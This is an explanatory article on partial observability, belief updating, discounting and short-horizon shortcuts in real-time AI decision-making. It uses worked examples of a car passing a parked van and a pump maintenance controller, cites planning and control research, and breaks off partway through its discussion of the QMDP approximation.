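# Partial observability and short-term shortcuts in real-time decision-making AI systems

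## What does it mean for an agent not to see the whole situation?

An agent, such as a robot or a program that acts on its own, faces partial observability when its observations leave out some of the facts that affect what happens next. Most AI systems that work in the physical world or on a live computer are in this position. A driverless car cannot see through a van, a program that runs a chemical plant gets readings from only some of the pipes, and a software agent working on a computer sees one window at a time. Such systems often have to act before they can find out more. A rule that ignores the hidden facts may work well for months, then fail when those facts decide the outcome.

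### A car, a van and perhaps a pedestrian

A car approaches a van parked at the kerb. There may be a pedestrian behind the van, about to cross. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the positions of the car and the van, the car's speed, whether a pedestrian is there and which way that person is walking. The *observation* is what the sensors detect, in this case the side of a van and an empty road. The agent, here the car's computer, picks an *action*, such as braking, holding speed or steering a little to the left. A *reward*, a number that the designers define, scores the result, with a small bonus for progress and a large penalty for a collision. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

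In *Detecting Darting Out Pedestrians With Occlusion Aware Sensor Fusion*, Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila (2023) cite an analysis in which 26% of accidents with crossing pedestrians involved a blocked view. They note that a camera may still see a pedestrian's head and shoulders over a passenger car, but a van can hide the person completely.

If the car had a perfect view of everything, its problem would be a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent in an MDP always knows its current state. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and an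 observation function O(o|s′,a), which gives the probability that the agent observes o after action a brings it to s′.

The idea comes from control theory and operations research. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) was an early treatment, and *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) reviewed later models and algorithms. AI researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) recommended it for planning problems but described the existing algorithms as very inefficient. Many in AI still start from a later paper by the same three researchers, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998).

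### Keeping track of what might be there

An agent that cannot know the state can still keep track of how likely each state is. Its *belief* b gives a probability to every possible state, in light of all that the agent has observed and done. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a) Σ_s T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives a prediction by updating the old belief for the ways the world may have changed. The factor O then weights each predicted state by how well it accounts for the sensor readings. The sign ∝ means that the results are finally divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the agent can then discard its full record of the past, because a correctly computed belief already holds everything in that record that bears on the present state.

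In an example with invented numbers, the car starts with a belief of 0.20 that a pedestrian is behind the van. Each second, a pedestrian who is there has a 10% chance of leaving, and if nobody is there, there is a 5% chance that someone arrives. The car stays in its lane, where the van blocks so much of the view that the camera would miss a pedestrian behind it 95% of the time. After one second, the camera shows nobody.

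| | Pedestrian there | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Prediction | 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22 | 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.78 |
| Chance of an empty view | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.209 | 0.780 |
| New belief | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The belief has hardly moved, as it should, since a blocked camera gives almost no information. Suppose the car had instead slowed down and edged left, to a spot from which it would miss a pedestrian only 10% of the time. The probability of a pedestrian being there and the view being empty is then 0.022, against 0.780 for no pedestrian and an empty view, so an empty view lowers the belief to 2.7%. A second empty view lowers it to below 1%.

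Whether a 21% chance of a pedestrian is low enough to drive on depends on the stakes. Suppose passing at full speed earns 1 point if nobody is there and loses 100 if somebody is, while passing slowly earns nothing either way. Full speed is then the better choice only when the probability of a pedestrian is below 1 in 101. At 21%, driving on has an expected score of about −20, even though "nobody there" is by far the most likely state. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that the most probable state alone is not a sufficient basis for action, because it leaves out how uncertain the agent is. Edging left takes a little time but makes a well-founded choice possible. The *value of information* is how much better the agent can expect to do by looking first. A POMDP needs no separate category for such actions, since any action can change both the world and what the agent finds out.

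All of this depends on a correct observation function. If the car's software applied the 10% figure while the van still blocked the view, its belief would fall below 1% in two seconds even though the pedestrian had not moved. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, produced a similar mistake in simulation. They model the street scene as a POMDP, and their software represents its belief as a set of simulated pedestrians, each a guess about the hidden person. In one version, the guesses walked out into view while the real pedestrian had not, and the software counted the empty road as evidence against them. Its belief that a pedestrian was there fell to zero, and the car accelerated. When the pedestrian appeared, after about 4.2 seconds, the car was going too fast to avoid a collision. A second version returned each guess to its starting place for as long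 as that place stayed out of sight. With that change, the car slowed down on its approach and passed safely.

### Situations that look the same

The van with a child behind it and the van with nobody behind it are an example of *state aliasing*, in which two states call for different actions but look the same to the agent. Kaelbling and colleagues give a simpler example, a corridor of four squares in a row with the goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It should go east from the first or second square and west from the fourth. A *memoryless* policy, which chooses an action from the latest observation alone, cannot do this. If it always picks east, the robot may get stuck against the far wall until a move goes wrong, which happens one time in ten in this example. Picking a direction at random helps somewhat, because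 the robot will sometimes make the right move.

A policy with memory can do much better. After one move east that fails to reach the goal, the belief update assigns a 10% probability to the first square and 45% each to the second and fourth. After a second such move, it assigns about 74% to the fourth. The robot has had the same blank view throughout, so it needs its record of past moves to tell that west is now the better choice.

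How much memory a task needs depends partly on the sensors. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can listen for the tiger, which slightly reduces its reward, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, which takes only a small counter as memory. If its hearing is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to reach five.

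A system with memory may still use it poorly. Chen and colleagues compared several controllers in their simulated street, averaging results over 600 runs. A planner that reacted only to visible pedestrians collided in 82.2% of runs. Adding a fixed rule to slow down near the obstacle reduced this to 41.3%. A policy learned by trial and error, using a neural network that carries information from one observation to the next, collided in 27.5% and drove nearly the same path no matter when the pedestrian appeared. The planner that kept an explicit belief collided in 5.3%. These results come from an idealised simulation by the designers of the best-performing method, and all five scenarios included a pedestrian, so a car that expected one was always right. The ranking still gives some indication of how much ignoring a hidden pedestrian can increase collisions.

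Memory also helps only if the agent has observed something relevant. A car that saw a child walk behind the van can use that information, but one that turned into the street a moment later has only its starting belief and whatever it can learn by moving to a better position.

### Later rewards and the clock

Most agents of this kind give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, and maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret this sum as the total reward the agent would expect to collect if the run had a probability of 1−γ of ending at every step. Such a run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which gives a rough *planning horizon* of ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. A 100-point penalty for a collision 30 steps ahead counts as about 4 points with γ =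 0.9 and 74 with γ = 0.99. A short horizon helps in some conditions, but it can lead the agent to treat a distant crash as no worse than a brief delay.

The system's clock determines how many seconds a step lasts. A *real-time* system repeats a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting on a fixed schedule. At ten cycles a second, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of one second, and the system has 100 milliseconds for each decision. On a graphics processor, the planner of Chen and colleagues averaged about 18 milliseconds in its main configuration and 89 in its heaviest, but many planners have to leave things out to meet computing deadlines.

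Waiting is also an action in such a system. The tiger stays behind its door while the agent listens, but a car that delays its decision to take another look keeps rolling towards the van, covering about 1.3 metres every tenth of a second at 30 mph. Engineers therefore work hard for small gains in time. A detector by Palffy and colleagues combines a camera with radar, whose signals can bounce underneath a parked vehicle, and its model of each sensor accounts for how much of the view is blocked. On real recordings, it detected crossing pedestrians an average of 0.26 seconds earlier than the camera alone, which is 3.5 metres of travel at 30 mph.

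### What counts as a shortcut

"Drive on unless someone is in view" works well for most parked vans, and it is fast. In the simulated street, the reactive planner took 6.5 seconds to pass the van when it did not crash, while the planner with a belief took 8.7. The rule is a typical *shortcut*, a decision rule that does well in the short run or in usual cases because it ignores hidden state that matters for safety, or relies on a visible stand-in for it, called a *proxy cue*. For example, a marked crossing usually goes together with pedestrians, but a car that slows down only at marked crossings will not slow down for the van.

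A shortcut differs from a plain error because it earns reward most of the time. As a result, training tends to strengthen it, and it tends to pass ordinary tests. A camera system that mistakes a fully visible pedestrian for a signpost has made a plain error, which earns no reward.

It is harder to tell a shortcut from a reasonable risk, because the two can look identical from the pavement. Any moving car accepts some chance of harm, since it can't drive through a city assuming that a child is about to run out from behind every van. *Improved occlusion scenario coverage*, a conference paper from the Technical University of Munich, warns that where much of the view is blocked, a vehicle that plans for hidden road users to emerge at the highest allowed speed can end up in deadlock. A reasonable risk differs from a shortcut in that the hidden fact affects the decision, so a car taking a calculated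 risk will slow down if a pedestrian becomes more likely, while a car following a shortcut will not. Chen and colleagues ran more or less this test on their own planner. When they raised its starting probability that a pedestrian was present from 0 to 0.8, the average time to get past rose from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds and the collision rate fell from 75% to 5.3%.

A single crash seldom shows whether the cause was partial observability or a short-term shortcut. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) that on 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near the school, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Other children, a crossing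 guard and several double-parked vehicles were close by. The published speeds don't show whether 17 mph already reflected the chance of a hidden child or the car would have driven at that speed past any parked SUV.

Machine-learning researchers also use "shortcut learning" in a wider sense, especially for image classifiers. A common example is a program that recognises cows by the grass under their feet and fails when the cow is on a beach. Grass is also a proxy cue, but the cow is visible in the picture, and the program's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. The car, by contrast, may not observe the fact that matters at all, and its own movements help determine what it will observe a second later.

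Shortcuts in this narrower sense can come from the decision problem, the planner, the training data, or the reward. The decision problem can favor a shortcut if gathering information would lose more reward than it gains within the agent's horizon. The planner may drop unlikely hidden possibilities to answer on time. The agent can learn a shortcut from training data if a visible cue accompanied the right action in nearly every example. The reward may depend only on what the sensors register, leaving the agent no incentive to consider the rest.

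## When does a short-sighted choice look best?

A shortcut can look best even to an agent that knows the rules exactly and makes no calculation errors. In an invented example, a controller in a chemical plant decides at every step whether to run a pump or service it. Each run earns 10. A good pump has a 10% chance of becoming worn by the end of a run. A worn pump delivers the same output and earnings, but has a 20% chance of failing on each run. A failure costs 100 and brings in a new pump. A service takes one step, costs 5 and leaves the pump good.

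### A controller that can see wear

Suppose first that the plant has a gauge that shows wear, and that the controller looks only one step ahead (a discount factor of 0). Running a good pump yields a reward of 10 and servicing it yields −5, so the controller runs it. Running a worn pump yields 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 on average, which is worse than −5, so the controller services it.

A good pump lasts ten runs on average before it wears, so the average cycle has ten runs and one service, and earns (10 × 10 − 5)/11 = 8.64 per step. Pumps never fail, because the controller never runs a worn pump. More foresight would add nothing here, since the only other rule worth considering, running worn pumps until they break, earns much less.

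### The same controller without the gauge

Without the gauge, a good pump and a worn pump look the same until one fails. The controller must rely on its belief b, the probability that the pump is worn. Running the pump has an expected reward of 10 − 20b, and servicing it still has a reward of −5, so a controller that looks one step ahead will service the pump only if b is above 0.75.

After a run without a failure, the belief update from the previous section gives

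b′ = (0.1 + 0.7b) / (1 − 0.2b)

The numerator is the probability that the pump survived the run and is now worn, which is 0.8b for a pump that was already worn plus 0.1(1 − b) for one that has just become worn. The denominator is the probability that the pump survived. For a new pump, the belief starts at 0 and rises to 0.10, 0.17, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.34 over the first six runs. The increases get smaller because every run without a failure is some evidence that the pump is still good. At b = 0.5, this evidence cancels out the added chance of wear, and the formula gives 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 again. The belief reaches 0.475 after twenty runs and approaches 0.5 without passing it.

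The controller therefore never services the pump. On average, a pump completes ten runs in good condition and five more in worn condition, the last of which ends in failure. The average reward is (15 × 10 − 100)/15 = 3.33 per step, with a failure every 15 steps. The controller's belief is correct throughout, and every choice maximises the expected reward of the next step. But a service makes up for its initial loss of reward over later runs, which the controller's calculation leaves out.

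A controller that plans further ahead can do better with the same information. Its belief depends only on how many runs have passed since the last service or failure, so its best policy is to service the pump after a fixed number of runs. If that number is four, the pump gets through all four runs without failing with probability 0.9026. Since some failures end a cycle early, the average cycle has 3.926 runs, and the controller earns an average of 10 × 3.926 − 100 × 0.0974 − 5 × 0.9026 = 25.01 per cycle. The average cycle lasts 4.83 steps, including service steps, so the controller earns 5.18 per step.

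| Service after | Belief in wear by then | Average reward per step | Average steps between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 0.10 | 2.50 | no failures |
| 2 runs | 0.17 | 4.40 | 149 |
| 3 runs | 0.23 | 5.01 | 73 |
| 4 runs | 0.27 | 5.18 | 50 |
| 5 runs | 0.31 | 5.17 | 39 |
| 6 runs | 0.34 | 5.07 | 33 |
| 10 runs | 0.41 | 4.55 | 22 |
| Never | approaches 0.50 | 3.33 | 15 |

Without the gauge, even the best planner's reward falls from 8.64 to 5.18 per step. That loss of 3.46 is also the most that a perfect gauge, or any inspection scheme, could be worth to the plant. A planner that looks only one step ahead loses another 1.85 per step.

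Without the gauge, choosing the best service schedule takes a higher discount factor than choosing to service the pump at all. With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, the policy that maximises discounted reward never services the pump. At 0.5, it services the pump after 14 runs, for an average reward of 4.14 a step. At 0.9, it does so after five runs. Four runs becomes the best choice somewhere between 0.97 and 0.98, a planning horizon of roughly 33 to 50 steps. With the gauge, a discount factor of 0 was enough.

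### Controllers with no memory

The four-run schedule needs a counter. A controller without one gets the same reading at every step, so under a fixed rule it must either always run the pump or always service it. Always running the pump is better, at 3.33.

Like the robot in the corridor, it can do better by choosing at random. If it services the pump with probability 1/7 at every step, whatever has happened before, it averages 4.18, with a failure about every 27 steps. Random servicing wastes some services on good pumps and misses some worn ones, but it limits how long a worn pump is likely to stay in use.

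Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proposed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that agents that don't estimate the hidden state should consider random policies as well as fixed ones. Their main example has two states that look identical. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves it in place. The rewarding action differs between the two states. A fixed memoryless rule can earn R at most once, after which it is stuck in the wrong state and loses R at every step. Choosing by a fair coin toss earns 0 on average. An agent that can remember its last action can alternate, which loses R once at worst and then earns R at every step.

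With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns a total of 10, alternation earns at least 8, flipping a coin earns 0 on average, and the best fixed rule earns −8. Since R can be any size, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. An algorithm designed for full information can therefore do much worse when some of the information is missing.

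Singh and colleagues show that a longer horizon does not help a memoryless agent under one natural way of scoring it. Under partial observability, a change of policy can raise the value of one observation and lower that of another, so there may be no memoryless policy that is best for every observation. One remedy is to score a policy by the average value of its observations, weighted by how often each occurs under that policy. This score equals the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ lengthens the horizon, but it multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. They take this as a reason to use average reward for problems with hidden state.

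The discount factor can still affect what an agent learns, because common learning rules do not compute that score. TD(0), for instance, estimates the value of an observation from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next observation. In an example that Singh and colleagues credit to Richard Sutton, two observations both lead to the same third observation with no immediate reward, but only one of them is reliably followed by a reward of 2 a step later. TD(0) gives both the same value, because the difference lies in a hidden state behind the third observation. If the delayed reward were an accident instead, TD(0) would still give both the same value.

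The best memoryless policy is also hard to find. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The paper notes that memoryless policies can still do fairly well in many partially observable tasks. A designer who tests one may therefore see good results and have little reason to add memory.

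Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied how agents learn in a version of the two-state problem where the observations can be pure noise. Their idealised learner averages over unlimited experience before each update. When it explored a lot, it settled on choosing left or right with equal probability after about 580 updates and earned 0. When it explored little, it swung back and forth between nearly always going left and nearly always going right, and earned about −1 either way. The low-exploration learner found the alternating policy in at most two updates, and earned the maximum of 1, when its last action was added to its input.

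### Why a shorter horizon can earn more

In the pump example, the controller has the exact probabilities. Most real agents have to estimate them from data, and then looking further ahead has a drawback of its own.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor that defines success from the one an agent uses to plan. It explains why a long horizon can hurt as a form of overfitting, in which a method with many options picks one that happens to fit the quirks of a small data set. If the rewards are known and there are no ties, the only policy that can be optimal at a discount factor of 0 is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in each state. As the discount factor rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, the paper's result implies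 that at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when the discount factor is close enough to 1. Errors in the estimated probabilities can then lead the agent to a bad policy in many more ways.

Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. The first comes from planning with a shorter horizon than the true one, and it falls to zero as the planning discount factor γ approaches the true discount factor. The second comes from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data but contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which grows 100-fold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The best planning horizon usually lies between the extremes.

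Experiments on 1,000 random problems supported this. The agent was scored with a discount factor of 0.99, and its model was estimated from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best discount factor for planning averaged well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in RockSample, a standard POMDP test problem, with a planner that knows the true model but can simulate only a limited number of futures. Reward was highest at an intermediate planning depth, and that depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

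A similar trade-off applies to how much of the past an agent takes into account. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) compare an agent's loss with unlimited data to the extra loss from having too little. They prove that a smaller representation of the state, such as a history cut off after a few observations, reduces the extra loss but may increase the loss with unlimited data. They illustrate this on artificial POMDPs and on a model of an electricity grid that uses real data, and report that adjusting the discount factor can improve the balance between the two losses.

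For the pump, this would mean that a plant with few records might do better with a crude rule than with a precise schedule fitted to noise. A short horizon can cause shortcuts, but it can also be a sensible choice when data is limited.

### Does hidden state itself favour a short horizon?

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that partial observability strengthens the case for short horizons. They start from the *Blackwell discount factor*, the level above which raising the discount factor no longer changes the optimal policy. It is 0 for the pump with a gauge and between 0.97 and 0.98 for the pump without one.

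They call the value an agent loses by planning with a lower discount factor γ, and with a model estimated from data, its *planning loss*. They split it into two terms:

planning loss ≤ bias + variance

Bias is the loss that the shorter horizon would cause even if the agent planned with the true model. Variance is the additional loss from planning with an estimated model instead. Both are measured in the true environment with the Blackwell discount factor γ_B.

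Building on Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, they show that the bias is at most

κ · (γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) · (δ/2)/(1 − γ_B(1 − δ/2))

Here κ is the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal for γ. δ is the largest difference in how the short-sighted and far-sighted policies' actions affect the next state, taken over the states where the two policies disagree. It ranges from 0 to 2. If the agent's choice of action doesn't affect the future, δ is 0 and a short horizon loses no value.

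Partial observability tends to reduce such quantities, because an agent that cannot tell several states apart averages over their differences. The pump example shows this for a simpler measure, the largest difference that any two actions can make to the next state. With the gauge, this difference is 1.6, because servicing a worn pump always makes it good, while running it does so only 20% of the time, when the pump fails and is replaced. For a memoryless controller without the gauge, the difference is 0, because the next reading is the same whatever the controller does.

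To test the idea, Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to three possible next states, and rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They gave the agent no memory and varied the number of observations it could distinguish by sorting the states into ten, eight, six, four, two or one groups. With fewer observations, the typical Blackwell discount factor fell and a short horizon caused less bias. With only one observation, an agent with a discount factor of 0 did as well as an agent with any other discount factor.

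However, the comparison is between agents with the same limited view. If the pump without its gauge goes through the same procedure, the controller chooses to run the pump at every discount factor. The short-sighted and far-sighted controllers both earn 3.33, so the short horizon has zero bias, which counts in its favour. The comparison leaves out the 5.18 that a controller could earn with a simple counter.

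Lefebvre and Durand argue that hiding state lowers the bias, but they assume that the best policy under partial observability does nearly as well as the best policy with full information. That is far from true of the pump, where hiding the wear raises the Blackwell discount factor.

Barfuss and Mann's results also suggest that much of the advantage of a short horizon comes from having no memory. They placed an agent in a small grid with one rewarded square and one penalised square. When the agent could see its exact position, it did best with a discount factor of 0.99 and little exploration. When it could sense only whether there was a wall to its east or west, it did better with a discount factor of 0.4 and more exploration, but its best average reward was about a tenth of what it earned with full sight. Letting it also use its last action or its previous observation halved the gap in best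 reward and moved the most successful settings back towards those of the fully sighted agent.

Barfuss and Mann report some benefits when an agent observes less. In a task where an agent harvests a renewable resource, merging several stock levels into one observation usually made learning about 10% faster. A few of the simplified views also led to a better result, but most led to a worse one.

Lefebvre and Durand's second experiment gives mixed evidence. They trained agents on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They used ten agents for each combination of five discount factors, from 0 to 0.98, and three levels of sensor noise, and tested each agent from 100 new starting conditions. Agents with the highest discount factor, and so the longest horizon, earned the most overall. With moderate noise, agents with some shorter horizons did better than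 agents with some longer ones, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. CartPole gives 1 point for every step until the pole falls, so an agent with a discount factor of 0 expects the same reward from every action and has no basis for choosing between them.

### What average reward says about rare failures

These results are reasonable evidence for using a shorter horizon when data are scarce and the aim is a high average reward, but they are much weaker evidence about safety. In the random problems of both Jiang and colleagues and Lefebvre and Durand, average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can lose in a single step is the difference between the best and worst ordinary outcomes. The loss from a pump failure is as large as the gain from ten good runs, and the loss from an accident at a chemical plant could be far larger. CartPole is closer to a safety problem because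 one mistake can end the episode, and the longest horizon did best there overall.

Rare failures also weaken the argument from overfitting. Suppose a worn pump failed once in 1,000 runs at a cost of 20,000. The expected loss per run would still be 20. Jiang and colleagues' largest data sets had 50 records of ten steps each. If each record covered ten runs of a new pump, the chance of no failures in all 500 runs would be about 84%. A model fitted to such records would contain no failures, and a controller that planned with it would not choose a service at any horizon. Cross-validation, which Jiang and colleagues suggest for choosing the discount factor, would not help, because the test records would contain no failures either.

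Even with correct probabilities and a long horizon, the policy with the highest average reward is not the safest one. Of the schedules in the table, only servicing the pump after every run rules out failure, and it averages 2.50 a step, less than never servicing it. The four-run schedule has the highest average, with a failure about every 50 steps. That failure rate may be acceptable for a water pump, but the calculation would favor the same schedule even if a failure injured somebody and the figure of 100 were too low.

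A designer can raise the penalty for failure. If it exceeds 150, even the controller that looks one step ahead will eventually service the pump, because its threshold drops below 0.5. For a controller with a long horizon, servicing the pump after every run becomes the best policy once the penalty exceeds about 383. A high enough penalty can therefore prevent failures in this example, but finding the right figure requires the true rates of wear and failure, which the plant's operators may not know.

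### Safety as a discounted sum

A discount factor below 1 also gives later accidents less weight, which safety requirements usually do not. The standard formal requirement is that the probability of ever reaching a bad state stays below some limit. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Rajeev Alur and others that no discounted reward can express such an objective exactly.

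Chakraborty and colleagues give a reward of −1 for the first visit to a bad state and 0 for everything else, including anything that happens afterwards. Without discounting, the expected total reward is minus the probability of reaching a bad state. Discounting shrinks the penalty for reaching one late, but for any given policy the expected total approaches its undiscounted value as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

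At a fixed γ, the ranking of policies can still be badly wrong. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of an accident on the first step and none after that, while another is certain to cause an accident after 100 steps. With γ = 0.95, the first policy scores −0.05 and the second about −0.006, so the certain accident looks much better. With γ = 0.999, the second scores about −0.90 and the ranking is right, but a certain accident after 3,000 steps would still look better than the 5% risk. A designer can choose a discount factor high enough for a known period of operation, though this brings back the problem of planning far ahead with an uncertain model.

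Chakraborty and colleagues used a planner with its default discount factor of 0.95, which gives a horizon of about 20 steps. They acknowledge that they did not calculate the resulting error for each problem and that longer tasks may be more sensitive to it. To check safety, they use a separate program that calculates, without discounting, the probability that the finished controller stays safe. Their method accepts the controller only if that probability is high enough.

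In one test, a robot moved through grids with hidden holes and needed a probability above 0.5 of never falling in. The method found an acceptable controller for all five grids of 5 × 5 squares, two of the five at 10 × 10, one at 15 × 15 and none at 20 × 20. Another tool, which searches directly through small controllers, succeeded on 19 of the same 20 grids, so nearly every grid had a suitable controller. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test whether the discount factor caused the failures.

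Whether a POMDP has a policy that keeps the probability of staying safe above a given threshold is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every POMDP. Checking one particular controller with finite memory is much easier, and the time it takes grows only moderately with the size of the problem and of the controller.

A requirement to stay safe forever can also fail to distinguish between schedules with very different risks over a fixed period. Any schedule that sometimes runs a worn pump will eventually lead to a failure, so servicing after every four runs and never servicing both have a probability of 0 of avoiding failure forever. Starting with a new pump, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure is about 0.005% with no servicing, 13% with a service after every four runs, 51% after every two runs and 100% after every run.

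## What do fast planners and controllers leave out?

The best service schedule for the pump was easy to find because it depends only on a count of runs. Most problems are harder. With a thousand possible states, a belief is a list of a thousand probabilities, and a planner has to find the best action for every such list. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes exact planning of this kind as typically infeasible, even over a fixed number of steps. The aircraft collision avoidance system being designed in that paper has to make a decision every second. When time is this short, designers use approximations, each of which saves time by leaving something out of the calculation.

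### Acting on the best estimate

The simplest approximation is to make a single best estimate of the hidden state and act as if it were correct. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*, and in one important case it is still optimal.

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a set level. The hidden state x is the distance between the true level and the set level, and the sensor is noisy. Three conditions must hold. The dynamics are linear, so the next x is a weighted sum of the present x and the control action u, plus noise. The cost is quadratic, which means that it grows with x² and u². The noise is Gaussian, following the usual bell curve. For this problem, known as LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, describe the optimal controller as linear feedback combined with state estimation:

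u = −K x̂

Here x̂ is the estimate of x from a Kalman filter, a form of the belief update for linear systems. K is the same gain that would be best if x were visible.

The expected value of x² is x̂² plus the variance of the estimate's error. The controller's action changes x̂ but not the variance, because the filter accounts for the action when it updates the estimate. This means no action reveals more about x than any other. Uncertainty therefore adds the same amount to the cost of every policy, and the controller can ignore it.

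Certainty equivalence, which treats the most likely state as the true one, can fail badly when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. A car that follows this rule drives past the van because the road is most likely empty. A pump controller that follows it never services the pump, because the probability it assigns to wear never passes 0.5. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos rejected the rule for aircraft because it would ignore an unsafe state only slightly less likely than a safe one.

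Even in the LQG case, the controller is optimal only for the model its designer wrote down. Bernhardsson and Åström note that a controller that can observe the full state has good margins for error. The system stays stable even if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that there are no guaranteed margins once the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter.

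His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. If the actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The designer chooses q, the weight on deviations of the state, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbances. With both equal to 1, an actuator that is 6% stronger than the design assumes makes the system unstable. With both equal to 1,000, 0.1% is enough. The actuator's true strength is hidden, but the design treats it as known. The filter uses the assumed strength to predict the effect of every action, so its estimates are wrong, and the controller then acts on them.

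Many LQG controllers have good stability margins, but Doyle showed that optimality doesn't guarantee them. He concluded that designers have to test each design. He also suggested that adding fictitious noise to the filter's model might improve the margins.

### Planning over a short window

*Receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, plans the best sequence of actions over a short window, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. Replanning corrects many errors, but each plan leaves out whatever lies beyond its window.

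Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 33 metres to stop. Its planning window is 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres at that speed. A broken-down lorry blocks the road, with no room to steer around it. As long as the lorry is more than 30 metres away, holding speed causes no collision within the window and scores best. By the time a plan includes the collision, the car is too close to stop, even though every earlier plan was safe for its full 1.5 seconds.

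A longer window would fix this example, but a more general solution is a *terminal constraint*, a condition that every plan must meet at its end. Here, a car that ends the window at speed v must have at least its stopping distance, v²/12 metres, of clear road left. If the car has one plan that meets this condition, it will have another at the next step, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and then brake. Control theorists call this property *recursive feasibility*.

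The argument assumes that the controller knows the state and has an accurate model. When part of the state is hidden, "clear road" has to mean road that nobody could step into before the car stops. If the planner counts the road past the van as clear because the camera shows nobody there, its plans will meet the constraint, but the car may still be unable to stop for the child. The stricter definition is safer, but it again risks deadlock where much of the view is blocked.

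### Assuming that everything will soon be clear

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced an approximation called QMDP, which uses the whole belief. It first solves the problem as if the state were visible. This gives a value Q(s,a) for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with full sight. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest average value under its belief:

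Σ_s b(s) Q(s,a)

A 21% chance of a pedestrian therefore gets 21% of the weight in the decision. But because the values are computed for an agent that sees the full state, QMDP in effect assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls this a "strong, crude assumption" that ignores the value of gathering information later. The assumption also makes the agent too optimistic. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that the QMDP value of a belief is never below the true optimal value.

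For the pump, the fully sighted agent is the controller with the gauge, which earns 8.64 a step. A service is worse than running a good pump by 13.64, which is the 5 it costs plus the 8.64 that an average step would have earned. Running a worn pump is worse than running a good one by 29.55, because it loses 10 on average, uses up a step worth 8.64, and four times in five leaves a worn pump that still needs a service, which adds 0.8 × 13.64.

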